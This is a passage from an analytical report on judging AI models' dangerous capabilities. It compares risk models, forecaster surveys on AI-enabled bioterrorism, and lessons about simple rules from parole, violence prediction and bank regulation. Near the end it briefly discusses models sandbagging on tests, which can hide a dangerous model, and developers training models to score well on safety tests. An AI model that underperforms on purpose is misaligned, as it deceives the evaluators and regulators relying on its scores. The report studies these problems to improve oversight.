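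None of the checks compares a prediction with harm that later occurred. The researchers hope to publish predictions before uplift studies report their results. One of their models already predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, the number of "double extortion" attacks per criminal group will rise substantially. In these attacks, the group both encrypts a victim's data and threatens to publish it. Security companies that track ransomware should be able to detect a rise of that size, but it would be harder to tell whether AI caused it, because new models would be released while the attacks were being counted.

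For now, the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They think the results are more useful for choosing which risks and defences to look at first.

### From a virology score to a pandemic

Forecasters can also estimate harm directly, without putting a number on each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

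The median expert put this at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. The survey ended in February 2025, and by April the institute and SecureBio had found that o3 already did.

The forecasters were therefore wrong by five years or more about when AI would pass the test, the only part of their answer that could be checked quickly. That doesn't show that their 1.5 percent estimate is also wrong, but it makes the estimate harder to interpret. Someone who gives a 0.3 percent chance overall, and 1.5 percent if AI passes the test, must think AI has at most a 20 percent chance of passing (0.3 ÷ 1.5). An early pass would surprise that person, so part of the extra risk may reflect a belief that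 AI is progressing faster in general, while the rest would come from what a model can do with its knowledge of virology, and the survey can't separate the two.

A later survey gives reason to doubt that people would change their minds as much as they had predicted. The same institute surveyed forecasters about the laboratory trial after o3 had matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues found that the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. Half the answers lay between 0.005 and 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned that AI had not helped the novices complete the core tasks, their median fell to 0.2 percent.

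The two surveys also differ widely on how much a test result should raise the estimated risk. Experts in the first expected a high score on a quiz to multiply the risk by five. Forecasters in the second imagined a new trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without, and their median estimate rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory is much closer to the danger than a quiz score is, so one would expect it to raise the estimate more. Some of the gap may arise because the surveys asked different people, and the second group had just seen a trial with disappointing results for AI. But a regulator would get a very different answer depending on which panel they relied on.

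Unlike a capability test, a forecast can account for safeguards. The median expert in the first study estimated a risk of 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. If the experts are right, these measures would remove about 90 percent of the added risk.

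Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates harm from a result that a trial could measure. In the abstract's scenario, AI raises the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the practical side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. This implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic (10,000 ÷ 0.005), so the estimate depends heavily on how many people such an attack would kill. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median figures, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

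Even ten years without an epidemic would barely help to choose between such estimates, because the chance of that happening is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent.

### Assumptions that people can argue about

The strongest argument for a risk model is that it shows people where they disagree. A 15 percent cut-off on the virology quiz also depends on beliefs about who might attack and how much the AI model would help them, but readers can't tell from the number what those beliefs are. In the Cybench pilot, anyone can see that the two groups differ over whether puzzles resemble real malware, and can calculate how much the difference matters. A numerical prediction can also be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and nothing like that happens, its builders have to re-examine their assumptions, whereas almost any outcome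 could fit a prediction of "significant" harm.

Risk models also let a regulator set a limit on harm. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A similar limit for AI could apply to any model and any threat, and effective safeguards would count toward meeting it. However, aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and count failures over many flights, while most inputs to an AI risk model are opinions about events that have not happened.

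An exact figure can hide how uncertain an estimate is. SaferAI's simulations produce a range, but it reflects only the doubts that the experts expressed, within a structure that the researchers chose. It doesn't account for a missing type of attack or an error that all the experts share. Murray and colleagues describe an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that places each risk in a broad band instead of giving a precise probability. That seems closer to what the evidence can support, although a model near the edge of a band would still be hard to classify.

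Suppose a regulator limited expected damage from the attack in the worked example to $40 million a year. Group B's answer of 38 percent for the hardest task gives expected damage of about $30 million, so the AI model would pass. Two members of group A answered 70 percent, which raises the figure to $56 million, and the model would fail. The formula doesn't determine which group is right, but it shows that the decision depends on how much AI helps criminals develop malware. An uplift study could measure that more directly than another set of puzzles.

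## What have other fields found about simple rules?

No one has yet compared an AI risk model's predictions with the harm that followed. Psychologists, parole boards and bank regulators can check large numbers of their predictions, because they later learn who reoffended or which banks failed. They have argued for about a century over whether simple rules can match more elaborate methods. Some of their studies compare a simple rule with an expert's judgement and others compare it with a more complicated formula, so a result that favours the simple rule can mean quite different things.

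### Formulas against experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one of the earliest tests of a simple rule, a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each of 3,000 offenders, Burgess took 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted the favourable and unfavourable ones. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

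By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the subject in a book, researchers had compared formulas with experts about 20 times. The formula did at least as well in every comparison, once a statistical error in one study is corrected.

Grove and Meehl's review covers 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. They defined a formula as any procedure that always gives the same prediction from the same data. This includes both equations with carefully chosen weights and cut-offs on a single score, so xAI's ceilings would have counted. They judged formulas or experts better in a study only if the gap between the two was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. The eight studies that favored experts had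 no obvious feature in common, and training and experience made little difference to how well experts did.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports the same collection of studies in full, so it isn't a second body of evidence. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16 percent. The 1996 count is the version most favourable to formulas, with formulas better in 64 of 136 studies (47 percent) and experts in 8 (6 percent).

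Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) reached a similar conclusion about mental health practitioners in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*. They searched 56 years of research, found 67 studies and calculated that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners' judgment. The two reviews probably share many studies.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues analyzed 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table shows how closely each kind of prediction correlated with what the person went on to do.

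| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas' correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in job performance, and the experts' 0.28 for about 8 percent. The formulas therefore predicted much better than the experts but still left most of the variation unexplained. Some of their lead may come from fitting the weights to the same people whose results the formulas then predicted. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not move ahead on either.

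Researchers have also fitted equations to an expert's past judgements to capture how much weight the expert usually gives each fact. Kuncel and colleagues report that such an equation consistently predicts better than the expert it is based on. The expert's usual weights are evidently useful, but the expert departs from them in individual cases, and these departures make the predictions less accurate on balance.

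### The evidence was the same on both sides

These studies test how people combine information after they have gathered it. Grove and Meehl accepted a study only if the expert and the formula used the same information, or if the formula used part of what the expert had. In most of the studies, the expert had more. They excluded studies in which each had information the other lacked, as would happen in a comparison between a standard quiz and a tailored suite. Their results therefore can't show that standard tests beat tailored ones.

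The formulas often relied on evidence that experts had produced. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, psychiatrists rated 30 features of patients with schizophrenia before electroshock treatment, including some highly interpretive ones about character. A scale that added up the ratings predicted the correct outcome, out of five, for about 81 percent of the 343 patients. The psychiatric staff's own predictions, made at a conference, were right about 45 percent of the time. The study may even have favoured the staff, because their predictions could have influenced the people who judged the outcomes.

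Most of the workplace studies in Kuncel and colleagues' review used assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates carry out simulated tasks and rate them. This evidence is expensive and specialised, much more like a tailored suite than a quiz. The formula did better than the assessors' overall verdict, but it relied on their ratings. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. For AI testing, that would be a reason to doubt a panel's informal verdict on a tailored suite, but not to replace the suite with a quiz.

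In 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of college grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude score and a school record. The counsellors had both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form about the student and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men. Sarbin's comparison changed both the evidence and the way of combining it, so it doesn't clearly support relying on standard evidence. The extra material could have been worthless, or the counsellors could have used it badly. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which fits either explanation.

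The studies also give only limited support for using a single cut-off. Grove and Meehl found that formulas that weighted several facts gave the best results, and that simple schemes such as unweighted sums seemed to work less well. Those weighted formulas are more like the weighted sum of benchmark scores that Vaccaro and colleagues propose than a 15 percent limit on one quiz.

### Predicting violence

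Psychiatrists once widely believed that they could not tell which of their patients would become violent. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008) says that this view has changed and that a range of methods now predict violence consistently.

Fixed-score instruments, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, give points for facts like a person's age and criminal record. The total places the person in a group with a known rate of violence. In *structured professional judgement*, often done with the HCR-20, a clinician rates a set list of risk factors and then decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The clinician can also consider factors that aren't on the list, such as a threat against a particular person.

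Fixed scores and structured judgement both standardise much of the evidence and differ mainly in how they reach a verdict. The 136 studies do not settle which is better, because the experts in them relied on what Grove and Meehl call "informal contemplation", sometimes with a discussion among colleagues. A clinician using structured judgement considers the same factors for every patient, and so is less likely to overlook one or to dwell on whatever seems most striking. The case for formulas over unaided judgement is therefore stronger than the case for fixed scores over structured judgement.

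Whichever method a clinic uses, most of the people it flags may never be violent, because a low base rate affects predictions about patients just as it affects predictions about AI models. Suppose a method flags 70 percent of the people who will become violent and 30 percent of those who will not. In a high-security hospital where 30 percent of patients will become violent, half of the flags would be correct. In an ordinary clinic where 5 percent will, only 11 percent of the flags would be correct, so a clinic that relied on the hospital's results could overestimate how often its own flags are correct.

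A flag in the clinic would still mean the person was about twice as likely as average to be violent. That could justify a longer interview or closer supervision, but it would be a poor reason to detain someone for years.

### Two ways to measure a bank's safety

In banking, both competitors are usually formulas. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. Regulators can compare capital with what the bank owns in two ways:

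leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (each asset × its risk weight, added up)

The leverage ratio treats a government bond and a risky business loan alike. The risk-weighted ratio requires little or no capital for the bond and much more for the loan, so in principle it should better predict which banks will fail.

Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000), in *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, tested both ratios on American banks from 1989 to 1993, a period with hundreds of failures. They also tested a third ratio, capital divided by gross revenue. The next table shows the share of failures a supervisor would have missed by flagging the 5 percent of banks with the lowest value of each ratio.

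| Ratio | Failures within one year | Failures in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 8.1% missed | 33.5% missed |
| Capital to gross revenue | 8.4% missed | 33.3% missed |
| Risk-weighted | 8.3% missed | 29.0% missed |

The three ratios were almost equally good at predicting failure within a year. In the second year the risk-weighted ratio was slightly better, and Estrella and colleagues report that it tended to do better over longer periods. They suggest using the simple ratios, which are easy to calculate, as an early signal alongside more complicated measures. They left out acquired banks, many of which were in trouble, so the ratios' record on weak banks is incomplete.

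The bank data also provide a real example of the base-rate problem. Estrella and colleagues counted each bank once for every year they observed it, and about 1.4 percent of these records ended in failure within a year. A leverage cut-off of 5 percent would have caught 573 of the 628 failures, or 91 percent, and wrongly flagged only 3.2 percent of the other records. Those rates are excellent by most standards, but failures were so rare that the false alarms came to 1,397, and only 29 percent of the flagged records ended in failure. With a cut-off of 2 percent, the level at which American supervisors had to shut a bank down, 67 percent of the flagged records would have ended in failure, but a third of the failures would have been missed.

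### The 2008 crisis

The best-known evidence for the simple ratio comes from the financial crisis. In their speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012), then at the Bank of England, examined about 100 of the world's largest banks. They counted 37 as failures because they went into resolution, an official procedure for failing banks, or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of the failed banks did not differ significantly from those of the survivors. The failed banks' simpler leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference. The simplest measure they tried, the market value of a bank's shares relative to its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted ratio.

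These outcomes depend partly on politics, because governments chose which banks to support. The result also reversed for smaller banks. Among about 8,500 American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for banks with simpler business, or that the leverage ratio may have lost some of its predictive value because American regulators already enforced a limit on it.

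*Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) also found that the leverage ratio's advantage depends on a bank's size. In an analysis of 417 failures between 2008 and 2012, the leverage ratio predicted the failure of large banks better than the risk-weighted ratio did, especially up to 2010. For smaller banks, both ratios were important. Yang's results are consistent with the speech on large banks but differ from it on whether leverage helps predict small banks' failures, so the evidence doesn't justify preferring the simple ratio for every bank.

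Haldane and Madouros also tested whether more indicators would help. They built a model from five common indicators of a bank's health: capital, quality of assets, management, earnings and liquidity (how much the bank holds in cash and similar assets). They fitted it to a random sample of the American banks, used it to predict failures among other banks, and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any one of its indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. Only about five banks in such a sample would have failed, which is very little data for estimating five weights.

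With samples of 1,000 banks, the model did better than the assumption of equal risk but worse than the liquidity indicator alone. The comparison with liquidity is less useful to a regulator than it sounds, because Haldane and Madouros could see afterwards which indicator to choose, while a regulator in 2006 would have had to guess.

### What banks do when a ratio has a limit

Banks could respond to the rules, and this may explain much of the leverage ratio's success. In a comment on the speech *The Dog and the Frisbee*, the economist José De Gregorio argues that leverage predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio mainly because most regulators had not limited leverage. Banks made sure they met the risk-weighted requirement, so weak and strong banks came to look alike on that measure. If regulators had limited leverage instead, he suggests, the risk-weighted ratio might have been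 the better predictor.

Risk weights let banks add assets without lowering their risk-weighted capital ratio. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $50 billion of business loans with a weight of 100 percent. Its risk-weighted ratio and its leverage ratio are both 8 percent. The bank then replaces the loans with $100 billion of mortgages, which De Gregorio says had a weight of 50 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are still $50 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio stays at 8 percent, but its leverage ratio falls to 4 percent. The bank is no weaker than before if mortgages are half as risky as business loans, but if the weight is too low, the bank is more fragile and only its leverage ratio has changed. De Gregorio points out that banks did use leverage to expand mortgage lending, and thinks the weight may have been too low.

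Banks also gained some control over the weights. According to Haldane and Madouros, the first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, had only five risk weights. From 1996 regulators let banks use their own models for some risks, and the second agreement, in 2004, extended this to the risk that borrowers wouldn't repay. A large bank's capital calculation could involve millions of estimated numbers, which made it very hard for outsiders to compare banks and gave banks enormous scope to exploit the rules. This makes the ratio harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that banks deliberately understated their risks.

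Banks can exploit a simple ratio too. Under a leverage limit, a safe asset requires as much capital as a risky one, although the risky one usually earns more. Estrella and colleagues expected banks close to such a limit to sell safe assets such as government bonds. They would then meet the limit with a riskier mix of assets, the kind of change a risk-weighted ratio can detect.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues at the Bank of England tested De Gregorio's explanation by comparing regions, using 2006 ratios for 76 banks with assets above $100 billion. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators had limited leverage before the crisis, and the leverage ratio was better elsewhere. This fits De Gregorio's explanation, although the regions differed in other ways and the groups were small. The study is also less independent of the 2012 speech than it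 appears, because both concern large banks in the same crisis and the economist Sujit Kapadia worked on the research behind each.

Buckmann and colleagues then asked whether several cut-offs would do better than one. They added a third measure, the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's reliable funding with its long-term assets. Their rule predicted that a bank would fail if it fell below the cut-off on any of the three. When the aim was to catch fewer than 80 percent of failures, the leverage ratio did as well alone as the three did together. For higher targets, the combination gave fewer false alarms. These are the cut-offs needed to catch 85 percent of failures:

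| Measure | Cut-off when used alone | Cut-off when all three are used |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

Each cut-off can be lower when the measures are combined, because a bank that passes one test may fail another. Buckmann and colleagues also found that the leverage and risk-weighted ratios together predicted failure better than the best single measure. Some of this advantage is automatic when researchers choose the cut-offs with hindsight. Three measures can then never do worse than one, because setting two of the cut-offs to zero gives the same result as using the third measure alone. The results broadly held with data from 2005, which makes it less likely that hindsight accounts for all of the gain.

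### How the three fields differ

In all three fields, researchers can check predictions against a later event, such as a crime, a job review or a bank's collapse. The fields differ in what is compared and in whether the people or firms being assessed can change the measurement.

| | Expert judgement | Violence | Bank failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler method | A formula | A fixed score | The leverage ratio |
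| Alternative | An expert's informal verdict | A clinician's verdict after a set list of factors | A ratio with risk weights |
| Could those assessed change the measurement? | Sometimes, as in an interview | Not their past record | Yes, by changing what they own |

The formulas that beat experts weren't always simple. Weights generally improved them, whereas for large banks before 2008 the ratio without risk weights did better. These results are compatible because researchers could fit a formula's weights to past outcomes, while the risk weights came from regulators or the banks' own models. A bank can also rearrange its assets to suit the ratio, whereas an offender who learns how the score works can't reduce the number of past convictions. An AI developer that trains a model to do well on a safety test is more like the bank.

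## When does a simple rule predict better, and does AI testing meet the conditions?

Adding detail to a rule, such as risk weights, can make its predictions better or worse. Statisticians explain this by splitting the average error of a prediction into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is error that would remain however much data the forecaster had, because the rule is too simple to match the real pattern. *Variance* is error that arises because a different sample of past cases would have produced different weights. *Noise* is variation that no method can predict. A simple rule usually has more bias and less variance than a detailed one.

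In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) demonstrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves matched their own samples better, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted new observations. They then invented a climate whose true pattern was a degree-3 curve. A degree-2 curve predicted its temperatures better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve can match the true pattern exactly.

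### How much data a detailed formula needs

Suppose a researcher wants to use an AI model's test scores to predict what share of novices would complete a laboratory task with its help. The researcher has trial results for n earlier models and a detailed formula with k weights to estimate from them. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the average squared error of such a formula as σ²(1 + k/n), where σ² is the noise. This assumes that the formula has the right form and therefore no bias. Noise affects every method equally, so the errors to compare are:

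- Detailed formula: kσ²/n
- Simple rule with one fitted number: b² + σ²/n

Here b is the typical error that the simple rule would still make with unlimited data. The detailed formula is more accurate only if

n > (k − 1)σ² ÷ b²

In this invented example, the detailed formula has ten weights, the noise is 30 percentage points (σ = 0.3), and the simple rule is off by 10 points (b = 0.1). The detailed formula then needs data from more than 9 × 0.09 ÷ 0.01 = 81 earlier models to predict better than the simple rule. The table gives the typical error of each method, excluding the noise.

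| Earlier models with results | Detailed formula | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 81 | 10.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 10 points |

The break-even number depends heavily on b. The detailed formula would need only 21 models if the simple rule were off by 20 points, but more than 324 if it were off by 5. The researcher can't know b without a lot of data. The calculation also averages over cases like those already observed, and a new frontier model often lies outside that range, where fitted weights can produce large errors.

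With the same noise and bias, a five-benchmark version of the uplift formula that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would need trials of more than 36 models to predict better than the simple rule. At METR's suggested rate of two trials a year, with one model in each, that would take over 18 years.

A developer that judges a new model by the most similar earlier ones faces the same trade-off. If it averages the results of m similar models, the variance is σ²/m, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. If the noise (σ) is 30 points, the typical error from noise is 30 points with one earlier model and 10 points with nine. But to find nine, the developer has to include models that resemble the new one less, which will probably increase the bias.

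### Equal weights

Forecasters can also combine several indicators without estimating weights, by putting them on a common scale and adding them up. The psychologist Robyn Dawes tested this on graduate students at the University of Oregon, using an exam score, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors would later rate them. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compares the results with those from other studies. The table's last three columns show how closely each kind of prediction correlated with the outcome.

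| Outcome | Cases | Indicators | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did better in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 78 cases per indicator, and slightly worse in the Illinois study, which had nine. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per indicator before they beat equal ones. The Oregon result fits Dawes's suggestion less well. The researchers estimated the fitted weights from half the students, or about 18 per indicator, so equal weights should not have had much of an advantage, and some of the gap may be luck. The admissions committee's figure of 0.19 is even less certain because it comes from only 23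 students.

Equal weights can do well because predictions often change little when the weights do. Dawes describes this as a "flat maximum". Take two uncorrelated indicators, X and Y. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y give them opposite priorities, but the sums still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of r with each other, the correlation between the two sums becomes

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

When two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73, Epoch AI's median, a combined score that gives the first twice the weight of the second has a correlation of 0.97 with one that gives it half the weight. A researcher who used the first weighting when the second was right would still rank models in nearly the same order. Among the four strongest Grok models, virology and Cybench scores had a correlation of about −0.1, which lowers the correlation between the two combined scores to 0.76. Four models are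 very few, but the calculation shows that the choice of weights can matter much more among the leading models than across all models.

One indicator sometimes predicts about as well as several. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers tried to identify the 30 firms out of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly on average, compared with about 78 percent for formulas with fitted weights and 80 percent for the ratio of assets to liabilities alone. The ratio beat the formulas by only about one firm, so the result shows that the extra indicators added little, not that they did harm.

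Gigerenzer and Brighton report a fairer comparison, in which researchers tested all the methods on new data. Across 20 data sets, both equal weights and a rule called *take-the-best* predicted more accurately on average than regression, although regression fit the known data better. Take-the-best compares two options on the most reliable indicator and moves to the next indicator only if they tie. It used 2.4 indicators on average, while the other two methods used 7.7. In one artificial data set, however, a version of take-the-best that accounted for how the indicators were related did better than the original.

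According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, early research found that equal weights did best when even the best formula explained no more than half the variance, there were ten or fewer cases per indicator, and the indicators were correlated. Researchers dispute how wide this range of conditions is. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) compared simple weights with regression in large prediction contests. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, says Dana and Dawes concluded that social scientists should almost always use simple weights. Nelson repeated part of their work with assumptions he considers more plausible, and he recommends regression except in very rare cases.

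Most of these studies are about comparing options. Take-the-best, for example, picks the larger of two cities or the school with the higher dropout rate. When critics objected that a correlation ignores the consequences of mistakes, Dawes replied that most social choices involve finding the best of several options, such as the strongest applicants for a fixed number of places. But a regulator has to decide whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms. Even a perfect ranking of the models on the market would not show whether all of them are safe or several are dangerous.

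Dawes recommends equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people know which direction each indicator points. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, but people disagreed about how to weigh its ability to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Researchers had ballistics experts rate bullets on each of the three dimensions and weighted the ratings equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure. Developers could combine several hacking tests in the same way to rank their models without waiting for an attack, but they would still have to decide what total score is too high.

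### Fitted portfolios and expert inputs

The data problem is even worse for investors. The standard method of choosing a portfolio uses past returns to estimate how much each asset will earn, how much its returns vary and how the assets move together, then calculates the best share for each. This requires 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simplest alternative is to divide the money equally among the assets, which requires no estimates.

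DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal shares with 14 fitted methods on seven datasets, and none of the fitted methods did consistently better. Using figures from the American stock market, they calculate that the fitted methods would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use only 60 or 120 months, according to *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the paper.

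The draft also shows how a small error can ruin a detailed calculation. Suppose two assets each return 8 percent a year, vary equally and move almost exactly together, so that half the money should go into each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent instead, the standard method would put 635 percent of the money into the first asset and minus 535 percent into the second, which means betting heavily against it. Equal shares would have been exactly right, but only because the assets were identical.

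Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the short samples, not the method. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, cites their example of February 2009, when American stocks had returned −5.66 percent over the previous 60 months and bonds about 3 percent. No sensible investor would have expected those returns to continue. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or made up plausible returns, fitted portfolios did better than equal shares. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit from the detailed method.

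Collins reviews the dispute and considers it unsettled. He used to repeat the claim that a fitted portfolio of 50 assets needs 500 years of data, but no longer treats it as established. He also cites research suggesting that much of the reported success of fitted portfolios disappears after correction for selective analysis. DeMiguel and colleagues use equal shares as a benchmark that a more elaborate method ought to beat, and do not recommend them as a strategy.

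The reply by Kritzman and colleagues matters for AI risk models, because most of the inputs to those come from experts instead of a fit to past cases. The term kσ²/n then no longer applies. Adding a step to a risk model doesn't spread a fixed amount of data more thinly, although it does add another guess that may be wrong. If m experts each make an independent error of typical size s, and they all share an error of size c, the average of their answers has

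squared error = c² + s²/m

With a shared error of 10 points and individual errors of 20, the average of five experts' estimates would typically be off by about 13 points, and the average of 50 by about 10. Adding more experts cannot bring the typical error below 10. A risk model can therefore beat a simple rule without any past cases, if the experts know something useful and don't all make the same mistake. Past cases are still the only way to check whether those two conditions hold.

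### When the scoring favours a rule

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that Meehl's finding in favour of formulas over experts is true "almost by definition" if there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable and success is judged on average.

His argument starts by sorting cases into groups with identical data. Suppose that 100 AI models had the same test results and 8 of them later turned out to be dangerous. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability, p, and what happened, counting a dangerous model as 1 and a safe one as 0. If q is the share of the group that was dangerous, the average penalty is

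q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average penalty is lowest when p equals q, which here means forecasting 8 percent for every model, for an average penalty of 0.074. Forecasting 30 percent for every model would raise it to 0.122. With other ways of scoring, the best forecast may differ from q, but it still depends only on q and the penalties. Someone who has the same data and no way to tell the 100 models apart can't improve on the group's rate. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that how predictions are scored determines the best way to make them.

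The argument shows that a best rule exists, but finding that rule requires knowing q. The argument does not support a particular cut-off set without using past cases. Recht also stresses that people can apply statistics badly, for example by choosing too many indicators or uninformative ones.

An expert may know something that isn't in the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 percent figure. Similarly, a specialist who notices that a small developer has trained its model mainly on hacking might be right to distrust the model's modest general score. Meehl's answer was to record how often experts are right when they call a case exceptional. If they do worse than the rule on those cases, their exceptions should be ignored. No such record seems to exist for AI evaluators,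 so we can't tell whether their exceptions are mostly right.

### The conditions applied to AI

The table combines Recht's conditions with those from the research on weights and the lessons from banking. Each verdict is about a fixed rule that predicts serious harm from test scores.

| Condition | Why it matters | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible outcomes | A rule can choose only from a fixed list | Partly met |
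| Recorded past cases | Without them, there is no evidence for where to put the cut-off | Not met |
| Stable link between score and harm | Past rates must hold for new models | Not met |
| Correlated cues | Mistakes in the weights then matter less | Partly met |
| A score that is hard to manipulate | Otherwise the score can change while the danger stays the same | Partly met |
| Success judged on average | The case for rules is about average performance | Not met for catastrophes |

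A developer usually has only a few options, such as releasing a model, restricting it or testing it further, and can use a rule to choose between them. Working out how a model might cause harm is more open-ended, and Recht notes that Meehl considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Anthropic, for example, had not tested its models on the kind of ambiguous hacking exercise that preceded its breaches, so a rule could not have flagged a model for its behaviour in such exercises.

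The number of past cases available depends on what the rule predicts. There are many for scores on other tests, and Ho and colleagues had 1,324. Fewer models have undergone serious elicitation. One large randomised trial has measured uplift in a laboratory, but it mixed several models. There are a handful of actual intrusions, most involving models whose earlier scores are unknown. A simple rule needs fewer cases than a detailed formula, but it still needs some for calibration.

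Even a rule based on good data can go out of date. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. The link between AI test scores and harm could shift much faster. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025, so a 2025 model and a 2026 model with the same virology score might give a novice quite different amounts of help. Safeguards and the computing power attackers can afford also change.

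Across a wide range of models, the cues are correlated, so their exact weights matter less, but the correlations are weaker among models of similar ability. General ability is only weakly correlated with whether a model will refuse a harmful request, so a rule that added up only ability scores would leave refusal out. When correlated tests share a fault, several high scores are hardly better evidence than one.

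An AI score is easier to change than a criminal record and probably harder than a bank's risk weights, at least if an outside body runs the test on private questions. Sandbagging is more worrying than contamination because it can hide a dangerous model, and nobody knows how often commercial models do it. Refusal and honesty scores are easier to change than other scores because developers train directly for them.

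Judging success on average makes sense for common cybercrime, where a regulator may care mainly about total damage across thousands of attacks. It makes less sense for a pandemic, where one miss could outweigh 99 correct verdicts. A regulator can give such a miss a much larger penalty and still calculate an average, which is consistent with Recht's argument. But that average would depend mostly on a few rare events, whose rates are the least well known.

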